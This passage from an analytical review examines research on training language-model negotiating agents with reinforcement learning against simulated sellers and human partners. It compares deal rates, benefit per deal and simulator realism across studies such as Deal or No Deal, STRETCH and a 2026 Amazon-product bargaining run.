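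These ratings give little information about the lost deals. The raters did not compare the planner before and after reinforcement learning, and they did not judge whether a seller would have accepted the buyer's terms or dealt with the buyer again. They only read the conversations, whereas people in tests of some other trained agents have taken part themselves. In a separate check, two annotators found ChatGPT's simulated users at least as natural as the people in the original conversations, but a simulated seller could sound natural and still concede far more or less readily than a person would.

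### A better planner against the same seller

He, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Planning Like Human*, tested whether better terms always mean fewer deals. If they do, a planner that improved on PPDPP's benefit should have closed even fewer deals than PPDPP. The conditions were nearly ideal, with the same version of ChatGPT, the same prompts and the same number of test cases. The new planner first learned from human conversations, giving more weight to moves that led to good outcomes. It then practised using tree search, which simulates several ways the conversation might continue before choosing a move.

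The resulting planner reached a deal in 140 of 188 negotiations, with an average benefit of 0.4108 per negotiation. Its benefit per deal was 0.55, the same as PPDPP's, so its whole advantage came from closing 25 more deals, a difference of nearly three standard errors. It also closed more deals than PPDPP's imitation planner, so the seller's willingness to agree was not what limited PPDPP to 115 deals.

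He and colleagues also let tree search choose some or all of the moves during testing:

| Moves chosen by search | Deal rate | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.55 | 0.411 |
| 22.3% | 83.0% | 0.37 | 0.310 |
| 51.4% | 94.7% | 0.33 | 0.312 |
| 60.3% | 96.8% | 0.30 | 0.286 |
| All | 97.3% | 0.28 | 0.273 |

Here the trade-off runs the other way. More search brought more deals, but on such poor terms that the buyer was worse off overall. He and colleagues suggest that search leads to more compromise because it ends the conversation as soon as the benefit passes a set threshold, whereas training favours the conversations with the highest benefit.

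They also warn that ChatGPT, acting as the judge, sometimes marked a patient's problem as solved far too early in emotional-support conversations, which distorted both the training rewards and the final scores. They do not report the same fault in bargaining, but a judge that recorded deals too early would inflate the deal rate and shorten conversations.

### Later planners with other sellers

*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen language model to propose four possible moves and a small trained network to choose among them. With Qwen2.5-14B, training raised the deal rate from 87.5% to 97.5% and the benefit per negotiation from 0.295 to 0.439. With Vicuna-13B, it raised the deal rate from 75.6% to 94.2% and the benefit from 0.347 to 0.381. Dividing benefit by deal rate shows that the benefit per deal rose from 0.34 to 0.45 with Qwen but fell from 0.46 to 0.40 with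 Vicuna, so the Vicuna buyer gained only by closing more deals. Some of these deal rates do not correspond to a whole number of the 188 test cases, so they must average several runs or use a different count.

Comparisons between papers are riskier than comparisons within one. Rakib and colleagues, for example, list PPDPP's scores as results for Vicuna-13B, although Deng and colleagues obtained them with ChatGPT. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same label in its comparison and reports the highest scores of all. Its buyer simulates many complete conversations with a seller that has a set personality and shifts towards the moves that worked best, without any training. With GPT-4o mini, it reached a deal in 97.9% of negotiations and scored 0.907 per negotiation, or about 0.93 per deal, so on average its prices were close to the buyer's target.

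However, the search tests its moves on a simulation of the same seller it then faces, an advantage that no buyer has with a stranger. Its reward depends on whether and how quickly the conversation succeeds, with no stated term for price. The search still obtained excellent prices, which suggests that the simulated seller conceded easily.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*. Their simulated seller keeps an explicit record of its beliefs, desires and intentions, and fixed rules limit how far one message can change them. They trained Qwen3-14B to both choose a strategy and write the message, and allowed up to 30 turns instead of eight. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the benefit per negotiation from 0.440 to 0.491, while the deal rate rose from 55% to 57%, or two more deals in 100 test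 cases. The trained buyer's requests for information also rose from 14.2% to 19.8% of all moves.

Ma and colleagues cap each score at 1, so a buyer gains nothing from beating its target price. Without the cap, the averages are 0.531 and 0.581, so some sellers went below that target. One variant of the training did worse than imitation on both measures, with a deal rate of 47% and a benefit of 0.389. It used a single estimate of expected reward for strategy and wording, which made it harder to tell which of the two had caused a good result. Its lower deal rate was a sign of poor training, because the buyer's benefit was lower too.

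With GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than the original ChatGPT, PPDPP closed 67% of deals and earned a benefit of 0.489, compared with 66% and 0.484 for a plain prompt. With ChatGPT in 2023, the planner had more than doubled the benefit of plain prompting. A list of strategies seems to help a model that bargains badly but add almost nothing if the model already bargains well.

### STRETCH: a reward for deals within a budget

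A system can also push for a lower price without rewarding the buyer for each dollar saved. *STRETCH the Boundaries* (Yu, Lee and Feng, September 2026) trained a single model in two alternating roles. In one role, the model sets a task for a buyer, such as aiming for $150 and paying no more than $180. In the other, it plays that buyer against GPT-4o mini.

To score a reply, the system simulates the rest of the conversation several times. The reward is proportional to the number of simulations that reach a deal within the budget, and replies that lead to walk-aways incur a penalty. The price doesn't affect the reward as long as it is within the budget.

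Suppose the buyer's budget is $100. One reply leads to deals at $95 in six of eight simulations, and another leads to deals at $70 in three of eight. STRETCH's reward is twice as high for the first reply. If the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the first reply gains the buyer $3.75 on average and the second gains $11.25, so an own-benefit reward would favour the second. If the budget falls to $75, the first reply earns no reward because its deals are over budget, while the second reply's three deals still count.

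The budget therefore determines how hard the buyer bargains, and the model's task-setting role learns to adjust it. If the buyer succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, the reward for setting that task increases with p × (1 − p). This product is highest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the buyer always succeeds or always fails. As the buyer improves, setting tasks that were once difficult brings little reward, and setting harder ones is rewarded more.

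With Qwen2.5-7B, the buyer's deal rate rose from 33% before training to 79% after it, and the average price fell from 83% to 61% of the initial price. With Llama-3.1-8B, the deal rate rose from 41% to 75% and the price fell from 91% to 73%. When Yu and colleagues made the tasks harder, aiming for a success rate of 20% instead of 50%, the Qwen buyer did worse on both measures. It reached a deal in 66% of negotiations and paid 83% of the initial price.

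These prices do not convert directly into the benefit score that other planners use, and Yu and colleagues do not explain how failed negotiations enter the average. The prices are also very low. If the initial price is the list price, 61% of it would be about $92 for the mattress, far below the $135 the buyer hoped to pay. GPT-4o mini both played the seller and judged the outcomes, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect adaptation to that model's behavior. They call for tests with people or other simulated sellers.

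## Dividing books, hats and balls with simulated and human partners

The Craigslist planners bargained only with simulated sellers, so their scores don't measure how people would have responded. In an older series of experiments, researchers trained agents on a simulated counterpart and then had them divide books, hats and balls with people.

*Deal or No Deal?* introduced the task. Two parties see the same five to seven items, and each has private point values that add up to 10 over all the items. They chat and then separately enter the division they think they have agreed on. If the entries match, each party scores the value of the items it receives; otherwise both score 0. After ten turns they may also stop without a deal, in which case both score 0.

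Suppose there are two books, two hats and three balls. One party values each book at 3 and each hat at 2, and has no use for balls. The other values each book and each ball at 2, and has no use for hats. If the first takes the books and hats and the second takes the balls, they score 10 and 6. If the second takes the books and the first takes the rest, they score 4 each. The parties can therefore raise their combined score by giving each item to whoever values it more. No item has a negative value, so any division leaves both parties at least as well off as they would be without a deal.

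### A gain that disappeared with people

The 2017 agents were small recurrent networks, which process a conversation one word at a time, and they learned from 5,808 conversations between crowd workers. They predate large language models, so their scores don't show what a current model could achieve. The experiment is still useful because it tested the same agents with both a simulator and people.

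The researchers first trained an agent by imitation, but it compromised too readily. They then trained a copy of this agent through 4,086 negotiations with a frozen copy, using a reward based on the learning agent's own benefit. They kept the counterpart fixed because, when both sides learned, their messages drifted away from human language. For the same reason, they added an imitation update after every four reinforcement-learning updates.

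Some agents also looked ahead. Before each turn, they generated 10 candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average score. The table shows points out of 10.

| Agent | Deal rate with simulator | Deal rate with people | Benefit per deal with simulator | Benefit per deal with people | Benefit per negotiation with simulator | Benefit per negotiation with people |
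|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 76.5% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 67.3% | 7.9 | 6.4 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 92.9% | 72.1% | 7.9 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 94.4% | 57.2% | 8.8 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the benefit per negotiation from 5.4 to 7.1 against the simulator, but with people the benefit fell from 4.7 to 4.3. The look-ahead agents followed the same pattern, gaining a point with the simulator and losing 0.6 with people. Differences of half a point between groups of human conversations could be partly chance, but the large gain from training in simulation did not appear with people.

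In negotiations with people, reinforcement learning beat imitation only in benefit per deal, although *Deal or No Deal?* reports the advantage without that qualification. The people also did worse, averaging 5.0 points per negotiation with the reinforcement-learning agent compared with 5.8 with the imitation agent. When the agents looked ahead, the people averaged 4.2 compared with 5.4.

The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the simulator than on people. People often chose to leave with nothing rather than give in to a counterpart that would not compromise. The agent that combined reinforcement learning with look-ahead also had the irritating habit of opening a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counteroffer, probably because those words usually came just before an agreement in the human conversations.

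The likely cause is that the simulator kept accepting worse terms. As the agent improved, the simulator agreed slightly more often, even though its average score in completed deals fell from 6.2 to 4.7. If worse terms never lead to more refusals, training does not discourage the agent from demanding more.

### A counterpart that accepts nothing

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the fault to the imitation data. About 80% of the human conversations end in agreement, so a model that imitates them tends to agree whether or not the terms are good. In one of their examples, the simulator values the only hat at 7, each of three balls at 1 and the books at 0. When the trained agent asks for the hat and the balls, the simulator replies "deal" and scores 0, while the agent scores 8.

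The trained agent had not learned to make concessions. When two copies of it negotiated with each other, both kept stating what they wanted until the turns ran out.

The 80% figure cannot be the whole explanation. One human conversation in five ended without a matching deal, and the imitation agent failed to agree with its own copy about 12% of the time. The learner therefore had some negotiations fail in training, but it is not clear that asking for less would have prevented those failures. The crowd workers probably made few demands as extreme as the trained agent's, so the simulator would have had few refusals of such demands to imitate. The earlier calculation for a buyer making a single offer showed the same problem with an overly agreeable simulator.

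### Changing the reward or the counterpart

Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together: rewarding the agent for fair outcomes and training it against a tougher counterpart. They trained six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three training counterparts.

The fair reward comes from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes. If the agent scores x and its counterpart scores y, the reward is

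x − a × max(0, y − x) − b × max(0, x − y)

The numbers a and b set the penalties for being behind and ahead, respectively. With both at 0, the reward is x, the usual own-benefit reward, which Chawla and colleagues call the selfish reward. For the fair reward, they set both to 0.75. The deal in which the agent scored 8 and the simulator 0 is then worth 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2, while a deal that gives both 6 is worth 6.

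When the agent is ahead, the fair reward equals 0.25x + 0.75y, so an extra point for the counterpart counts three times as much as an extra point for the agent. When the agent is behind, the reward is 1.75x − 0.75y, which falls as the counterpart gains. Scores of 7 for the agent and 10 for the counterpart give a reward of only 4.75, while scores of 6 each give 6, although both parties score more points in the first case. A deal of 3 against 10 gives −2.25, which is worse than no deal. The formula can therefore describe a person who gives up points to avoid an unfair division.

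Chawla and colleagues first trained an imitation model. They then trained one selfish agent and one fair agent against a frozen copy of it. Finally, they trained four more agents against frozen copies of those two, covering every combination of selfish or fair reward with selfish or fair counterpart. Each reinforcement-learning agent practised in nearly 16,000 conversations. If a conversation reached 20 utterances, it ended and both sides received 0. This cut-off represented a walk-away, so an agent that kept demanding too much from an equally stubborn counterpart earned nothing.

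### Fewer failures under the same selfish reward

Each agent then negotiated with 90 to 103 people, 583 in all, and nobody took part twice. Chawla and colleagues count every negotiation without agreement as a walk-away. Joint points are the sum of the agent's and the person's scores.

| Reward | Training counterpart | Walk-aways | Agent's benefit per deal | Agent's benefit per negotiation | Person's benefit per negotiation | Joint points per negotiation |
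|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitation | 19.8% | 6.96 | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 |
| Selfish | Fair | 24.4% | 6.88 | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 9.7% | 6.54 | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 |
| Fair | Imitation | 5.2% | 6.32 | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.0% | 6.43 | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.2% | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 |

The first row shows the standard agent, trained in essentially the same way as the 2017 agent. Replacing its training counterpart with a selfish agent cut walk-aways from 19 in 96 negotiations to 10 in 103. The reward did not change, and a failed negotiation still earned 0 with no extra penalty. Training against a fair counterpart did not help, probably because that counterpart was also easy to exploit.

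The fall of 10 percentage points is about twice its standard error, so the true effect could be between almost nothing and about 20 points. Across all three selfish agents, the training counterpart had a statistically significant effect on walk-aways (p = 0.02). However, each row comes from a single trained agent, and another training run with the same settings might have produced an agent that behaves differently.

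The standard agent earned the most points per deal of the six agents. The selfish agent trained on a selfish counterpart earned 0.42 points less per deal but 0.32 more per negotiation. Neither difference is larger than about one standard error, and Chawla and colleagues found no significant differences between the six agents in points per negotiation. The difference was much clearer for the human partners, who scored 1.48 points more per negotiation with this selfish agent than with the standard one, or more than three standard errors. The standard agent's stubbornness considerably lowered its partners' scores without clearly raising its own.

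About 70% of the increase in joint points came from closing more deals. The rest came from better deals, which averaged 13.39 joint points instead of 12.82. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to find solutions that suit both sides. In one of their examples, the agent scored 7 and the person 10, though the person got a hat that was worth nothing to them and 1 point to the agent.

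Few negotiations with the three fair agents ended in a walk-away, whichever counterpart the agent had trained with, but their deals were worth less in total, at 12.0 to 12.7 joint points. This fits their reward formula, which rewards equal scores rather than high joint ones. The fair agents did not always insist on equality, however. One immediately accepted a deal that gave it 4 points and the person 8, which was worth only 1 under its own reward.

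Some failures look more like confusion than hard bargaining. In the example at the start of this section, with two books, two hats and three balls, the standard agent opened by asking for the books and hats, which would have given it 10 points and the person 6. The person asked for the books instead, which were worth only 4 to them. The agent then demanded the balls and the books, which would have left the person with worthless hats, and the person walked away. Another selfish agent, trained on a fair counterpart, refused an offer worth 8 points and repeated its demand for all 10 until the person left.

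The people had little financial reason to tolerate this. They received about $2 for taking part, whatever the outcome, and 15 of them won $10 in a lottery that favoured good performance and effort. That comes to about 26 cents per negotiation. With more money at stake, fewer people might have walked away.

The walk-away rates also depend on manual corrections. In nearly 30% of cases, the two final entries did not match, mostly because the agent or the person had made a mistake. Chawla and colleagues worked out the intended deal from the conversation and discarded the few cases that remained unclear. In the 2017 experiment, every mismatch counted as a failure, so some of those failures were probably clerical errors. The deal rates of the two experiments are therefore not comparable.

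After the negotiation, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. Fair agents received significantly higher ratings on both. Among the selfish agents, the one trained on a selfish counterpart was rated highest, close to the fair agents. In 388 conversations between each pair of agents, it also consistently scored highly and left its counterparts with high scores. The other two selfish agents exploited fair ones but ended with extremely low scores when they negotiated with each other.

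Training against a single stubborn counterpart still exposes an agent to only one kind of negotiator. Chawla and colleagues suggest that an agent meant to earn the most for itself should train with a variety of personalities and learn to recognise which one it is facing. They tried this, but training became unstable. One explanation they offer is that the conversations are too short for the agent to infer what kind of counterpart it has.

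### How today's simulated counterparts differ from people

A modern simulated counterpart has been trained on far more than a few thousand cooperative conversations. If it gives in too easily, the cause is more likely its training to be agreeable than the 80% figure.

Several bargaining studies find language models more accommodating than people. *Talking terms*, a study of supply-chain bargaining, compared language models with people in an earlier experiment and found the models more inclined to reach agreement. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a buyer that offered $350, received a counteroffer of $375, and then lowered its offer. The simulated seller still made a deal, but the researchers expect that such a move would stall a negotiation with a person.

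Similar overall results can hide such differences, as Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then gave groups of language models the same starting positions. In the medium-difficulty version, GPT-4o groups captured 62% of the possible gains and human groups 59%. GPT-4o often offered many chips for few, and its counterparts usually accepted. People tended to propose equal swaps and were refused more often. People and models never traded with each other, so GPT-4o's higher acceptance rate may simply reflect its more generous offers. Testing whether a model is a realistic counterpart would require showing it and people the same offers.

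Negotiators can have a high deal rate without being too agreeable. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts, and 98.9% ended in agreement. Their theoretical benchmark predicts near-universal agreement, because it has rational parties agreeing within two rounds whenever both can gain.

Other models walk away too often. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in an angry dispute between a buyer and a seller over a sports jersey. People walked away in 13% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 0%, GPT-4.1-mini in 18%, GPT-4.1 in 22% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 53%. Newer models have replaced all four, but the spread is a reason not to assume that every language model is too agreeable. The role can also matter. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini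 as a buyer showed almost none of the rigidity that people did, while GPT-4o-mini as a seller was slightly more rigid than people.

Small changes to the set-up can also matter more than the choice of model. Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, had language models negotiate a regulation among several parties, with an authority deciding whatever remained unsettled after 15 turns. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement, even when the models could reason privately before replying. When each agent kept short notes on concessions and open issues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2 reached agreement in 84 of 90 negotiations. Neither result matches human behaviour. People reject about 16% of offers in ultimatum games, where one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing, and negotiations over real US regulations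 reach full consensus about a third of the time.

An agent trained against counterparts that almost never agree might learn that concessions are useless, or it might learn to offer too much, as did the buyer who practised with stubborn sellers.

### Comparisons with real customers

Most of these human participants were playing roles, and a person told to want a jersey or a flight has less reason to lose interest than a real customer. Chen (2026) avoided this problem in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* by using 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at several points and asked a language model to write the customer's next message. Another model rated both the real and the simulated message from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding), based on how close the customer seemed to buying.

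Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. The customer seemed to be considering a purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. On average, simulated non-buyers scored 0.40 too high and simulated buyers 0.09 too high. When the simulator was told that it could be uninterested or impatient, non-buyers scored 0.10 too high and buyers 0.19 too low. Because the difference between the two groups' errors barely changed, Chen concludes that instructions do not solve the problem.

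That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator could show such a gap. Suppose that half of all customers say no at some point and never buy, while the other half ask about the price and buy. The simulator is given only the conversation so far, which doesn't reveal which kind of customer it is simulating. If it says no exactly half the time, it will say no less often than the real non-buyers and more often than the real buyers. The errors that remained after the instruction have this pattern.

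The average error is better evidence. Buyers made up about half of Chen's test sample but only 28% of all customers. Weighting the groups by their true shares gives an average error of +0.31 without the instruction and +0.02 with it. The original simulator clearly showed too much interest, and the instruction allowing it to lose interest removed most of that bias. The instruction may not have produced refusals at the right moments, though. Chen also tested only single replies, and a small bias in each reply could grow over a whole conversation.

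For training, the response to pressure matters most. After the agent made a sales pitch, 45% of real customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the difference was negligible. An agent rewarded for simulated customers' apparent interest would therefore learn to pitch more than it should. Chen did not train such an agent, so the size of that effect is unknown.

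Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found that simulated customers made service tasks easier, in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were more polite, gave more information up front and pushed back less. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to behave like users than it did with people, which the researchers attribute to the models' trouble following the instructions for each role. Rewriting one simulator's instructions to make it more human brought it closer to people in some respects but further away overall. The tasks were airline and retail requests, not negotiations, but they involve the same kind of simulator.

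The problem diagnosed in 2017 is therefore still a risk to check for, because a negotiator trained with a counterpart that yields under pressure is still rewarded for applying it. The direction of the simulator's error now depends on the model, its role and its instructions. Comparing deal rates is not enough to detect this error, because a simulator could refuse as often as people do but at random. Researchers also need to know how much more often it refuses as the terms get worse.

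A realistic counterpart may not be enough if training leaves out other features of the market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a negotiator that trained only on isolated negotiations and made far fewer deals once rival agents competed for the same scarce demand. Training with rivals prevented that drop, but the new agent failed because some of its inputs had different values in use than in training.

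People may also behave differently when they know they are dealing with software. Participants in the 2017 experiment were told that their counterpart was human, and few seemed to notice that it was not. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a study of economic games in which 3,552 participants showed less trust, cooperation and fairness towards an opponent they knew to be a language model. Even a simulator that perfectly copied how people bargain with each other could therefore be more cooperative than a person who knows that the negotiator is a machine.

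## A buyer whose deal rate fell and then recovered during training

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a training run in which a buyer's deal rate fell, then rose above its starting level, while the buyer obtained much better prices. They present this as evidence that reinforcement learning contributes more than model size to "resolving the negotiator's dilemma". Their results with the seller used in training support that view, but the trade-off between better prices and more deals returns when the buyer faces a stronger seller.

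### Products with known limits

The buyer and seller bargain over products from AmazonHistoryPrice, a dataset that Xia, He and colleagues compiled from a price-tracking website for *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (2024). It covers 930 popular Amazon products in 18 categories. Each product's highest recorded price is the list price, its lowest is the seller's cost, and the buyer's budget is 80% of the list price. Both reservation prices are therefore known, unlike in the Craigslist cases. For 44 products, the cost is at least as high as the budget, so no price benefits both sides. Liu and colleagues trained on 802 products and kept the other 128 for testing.

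The buyer and the seller both start as Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and only the buyer learns. As described earlier, a program blocks sales below the seller's cost, and the buyer's reward is 0 for no deal and −1 for breaking its budget or the format. If the budget is B, the cost is C and the two agree on a price P, the reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|

When the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget, every price the seller can accept is too high for the buyer, so the buyer's best possible reward is 0.

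One of the products is a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24, so the surplus is $32.76. If the buyer pays $30, its reward is 26/32.76, or about 0.79. If it pays its full budget of $56, its reward is 0, the same as for leaving without the cologne, so it has no incentive to close a deal at that price.

### Four phases in one run

In each training iteration, the buyer negotiated for each of 64 products eight times, and the eight attempts at a product formed a GRPO group. A negotiation lasted at most six rounds, and the buyer spoke first in each round. Liu and colleagues divide the run of 60 iterations, or about 30,700 negotiations, into four phases.

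During the first 12 iterations, the buyer's opening offers fell steeply as a fraction of its budget. This is probably because GRPO compares deals within a group, so a single excellent deal leads it to discourage the modest ones. The −1 penalty also strongly encouraged the buyer to stay within its budget, which it learned to do within a few iterations.

Between iterations 12 and 20, the opening offers reached a low point and the deal rate fell to its minimum for the run. Liu and colleagues call this a deadlock and write that the seller consistently walked away, but they also found that conversations were longest in this period. A seller that quits shortens a conversation, so many of these negotiations probably ran out of turns instead. The average reward levelled off because a few very good deals made up for the extra failures.

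From iteration 20 to iteration 30, the buyer opened somewhat higher, and its deal rate and reward both rose. This happened without an extra penalty in the reward for failing to agree. If six of eight attempts at a product fail and two close with a reward of 0.5 because the buyer happened to concede, the group mean is 0.125. Each deal then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so GRPO reinforces the concessions.

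After iteration 30, the opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate stayed near 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to persuasive skills that the buyer had lacked during the deadlock. The buyer also learned to leave the negotiation instead of exceeding its budget when no deal was possible, and its average reward on those products rose from −0.44 to nearly zero over the run.

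If Liu and colleagues had stopped at iteration 20, after about 10,000 negotiations, they would have reported another case of better terms with fewer deals. The Craigslist planner learns too differently for a direct comparison, but it had only 1,000 practice negotiations, and its deal rate might also have recovered with more training. The four phases describe a single run, so it is unclear whether other runs would follow the same pattern.

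### A bottle of cologne before and after training

Liu and colleagues publish two negotiations over the cologne. The untrained buyer opened at $50, 89% of its budget. The seller asked for $60. The buyer then offered $56, said this was its maximum, and bought the cologne at that price, earning a reward of 0.

The trained buyer opened at $10 and said its budget was tight. The seller replied it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30, saying this was the most it could pay, although it could have paid $56. The seller accepted.

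Liu and colleagues describe this as a combination of aggressive anchoring and persuasion over several turns. An anchor is an early figure that pulls later figures towards it, and here it lowered the price more than the persuasion did. The same seller model with the same cost asked for $60 after an offer of $50, but only $30 after an offer of $10. The trained buyer's later messages never got the price below $30, and at most kept the seller from holding out for $35.

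### Results on products not used in training

On the 128 test products, training raised the deal rate from 73.4% to 92.0% and the buyer's share of the surplus per deal from 0.24 to 0.84. Both deal rates include any products on which no deal was possible. If the test set resembles the full dataset, a buyer that stays within its budget can reach a deal on at most about 95% of them.

The average reward rose from 0.013 to 0.766, partly because the buyer obeyed the rules more often. Multiplying deal rate by share per deal gives a benefit per negotiation of about 0.18 before training and 0.77 after it. This benefit rose by 0.60, while the reward rose by 0.75. Most of the gap comes from penalties the trained buyer no longer incurred. Before training, it had offered more than its budget in 10.4% of negotiations.

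Better terms account for nearly all the gain in benefit. If the buyer had kept its original share per deal and only raised its deal rate to 92%, its benefit would have risen from 0.18 to 0.22.

The general-purpose models that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, closed 91.8% of negotiations and took 0.44 of the surplus per deal. Kimi K2 Thinking, a much larger open-weight model than Qwen3-30B, closed 91.2% and took 0.37. These two and the trained buyer were all close to the maximum deal rate, so they differed almost entirely in price. The trained buyer earned nearly twice as much per negotiation as GPT-5.4 without giving up any deals, so in this setting there was no trade-off between earnings and deals reached.

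### Sellers that beg, insult or refuse

Liu and colleagues then changed the seller's instructions without retraining the buyer. The begging seller acts desperate and pleads for a better deal at every turn, the insulting seller threatens the buyer and uses harsh language, and the unyielding seller refuses almost every offer. The GPT-5.4 buyer in the table uses high reasoning effort.

| Seller | Deal rate, untrained Qwen | Deal rate, trained Qwen | Deal rate, GPT-5.4 | Reward, untrained Qwen | Reward, trained Qwen | Reward, GPT-5.4 |
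|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.4% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Begging | 59.4% | 76.6% | 89.3% | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Insulting | 35.4% | 73.2% | 63.7% | −0.16 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Unyielding | 0.8% | 40.0% | 6.6% | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The trained buyer earned the most from every seller. It closed far fewer deals than GPT-5.4 with the begging seller and six times as many with the unyielding seller, though its low reward from the latter suggests that it had to concede a lot. A buyer that raises its offer whenever the seller refuses will pay an unyielding seller more without having to recognise that the seller is unyielding.

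GPT-5.4 earned less than the trained buyer from the begging seller mainly because it already earned less from the default one. Replacing the default seller with the begging one lowered GPT-5.4's reward by only 0.02, compared with 0.07 for the trained buyer. These figures give little support to Liu and colleagues' suggestion that general-purpose models do badly against the begging seller because of "artificial empathy".

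The size of the trained buyer's advantage is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix and main text report different rewards for GPT-5.4. Against the insulting seller, GPT-5.4's reward is 0.227 in the appendix, which the table uses, and 0.126 in the main text. Against the unyielding seller, it is 0.026 in the appendix and −0.001 in the main text. The trained buyer does better than GPT-5.4 on either set of figures, but its reward from the insulting seller is about twice GPT-5.4's using the appendix figure and about four times using the main text figure.

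### A stronger seller brings the trade-off back

The most demanding test replaced the Qwen seller with GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, a seller the buyer had not trained against. The trained buyer closed 75.0% of these negotiations. An untrained GPT-5.4 buyer closed 91.4% against the same seller, but on much worse terms. The gap of 16.4 percentage points is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

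Liu and colleagues list 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward and its share of the surplus per deal. The two figures would match if every negotiation ended in a deal, but the reported deal rate is 75%. At that rate, a buyer that takes 0.408 in each deal and nothing from failures earns an average of 0.306 per negotiation, so the two figures cannot both be right. Rounding does not explain the discrepancy, because Appendix D.2 gives 0.4081 for both, with the same standard error of 0.0208.

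The column for share per deal most likely counts failed negotiations as zeros in this test. The GPT-5.4 buyer's row also has the same value, 0.1823, for reward and share per deal. The trained buyer's two values with the begging seller are nearly the same, at 0.695 and 0.699, despite a deal rate of 77%. The same mistake would also explain the DeepSeek-V3.1 result in the main test, where the reward was too high for the reported deal rate and share. The table shows what follows if the figures are averages over all negotiations, and what follows if they are averages over deals only.

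| Meaning of the published share | Buyer | Deal rate | Benefit per deal | Benefit per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all negotiations | Trained Qwen | 75.0% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Average over all negotiations | GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average over deals only | Trained Qwen | 75.0% | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Average over deals only | GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

On either reading, the trained buyer closed fewer deals than the GPT-5.4 buyer but earned considerably more per negotiation. In this it resembles the firm bicycle buyer. On the more likely reading, the trained buyer earned 0.23 more of the surplus per negotiation than the GPT-5.4 buyer, and the seller earned 0.39 less. The difference, 0.16 of the surplus, went to neither side.

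The trained buyer still closed more deals with the GPT-5.4 seller than its untrained version did, 75.0% against 60.5%. But the untrained buyer made an offer over its budget in 32.4% of these negotiations, which ended them automatically, and only about 7% failed for any other reason. The trained buyer never exceeded its budget, so the 25% of its negotiations that failed did so because the two sides did not agree within it. Some of the untrained buyer's over-budget offers may have come after the seller had refused everything within the budget, and those negotiations would have failed anyway. Even so, the deal rate rose mainly because the trained buyer stayed within its budget, and the increase does not show that the buyer had become easier to agree with.

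### Words or prices?

According to Liu and colleagues, the deal rate held up in the final phase because the buyer had learned to persuade the seller to lower its price. They did not test the buyer's words separately from its prices, and prices alone could produce the same result. In the earlier calculation with several offers, opening low and then conceding raised both the deal rate and the average gain without any persuasion. During the deadlock, the buyer may simply have opened low and conceded too little. The published training curves show its opening offers but not the size of its later concessions, so they cannot show whether persuasion or pricing explains the result.

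Conversation length is also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues point out that conversations grew longer in the final phase, but extra rounds allow more offers as well as more arguments. Where a deal was possible, the number of turns also levelled off below the peak it had reached during the deadlock.

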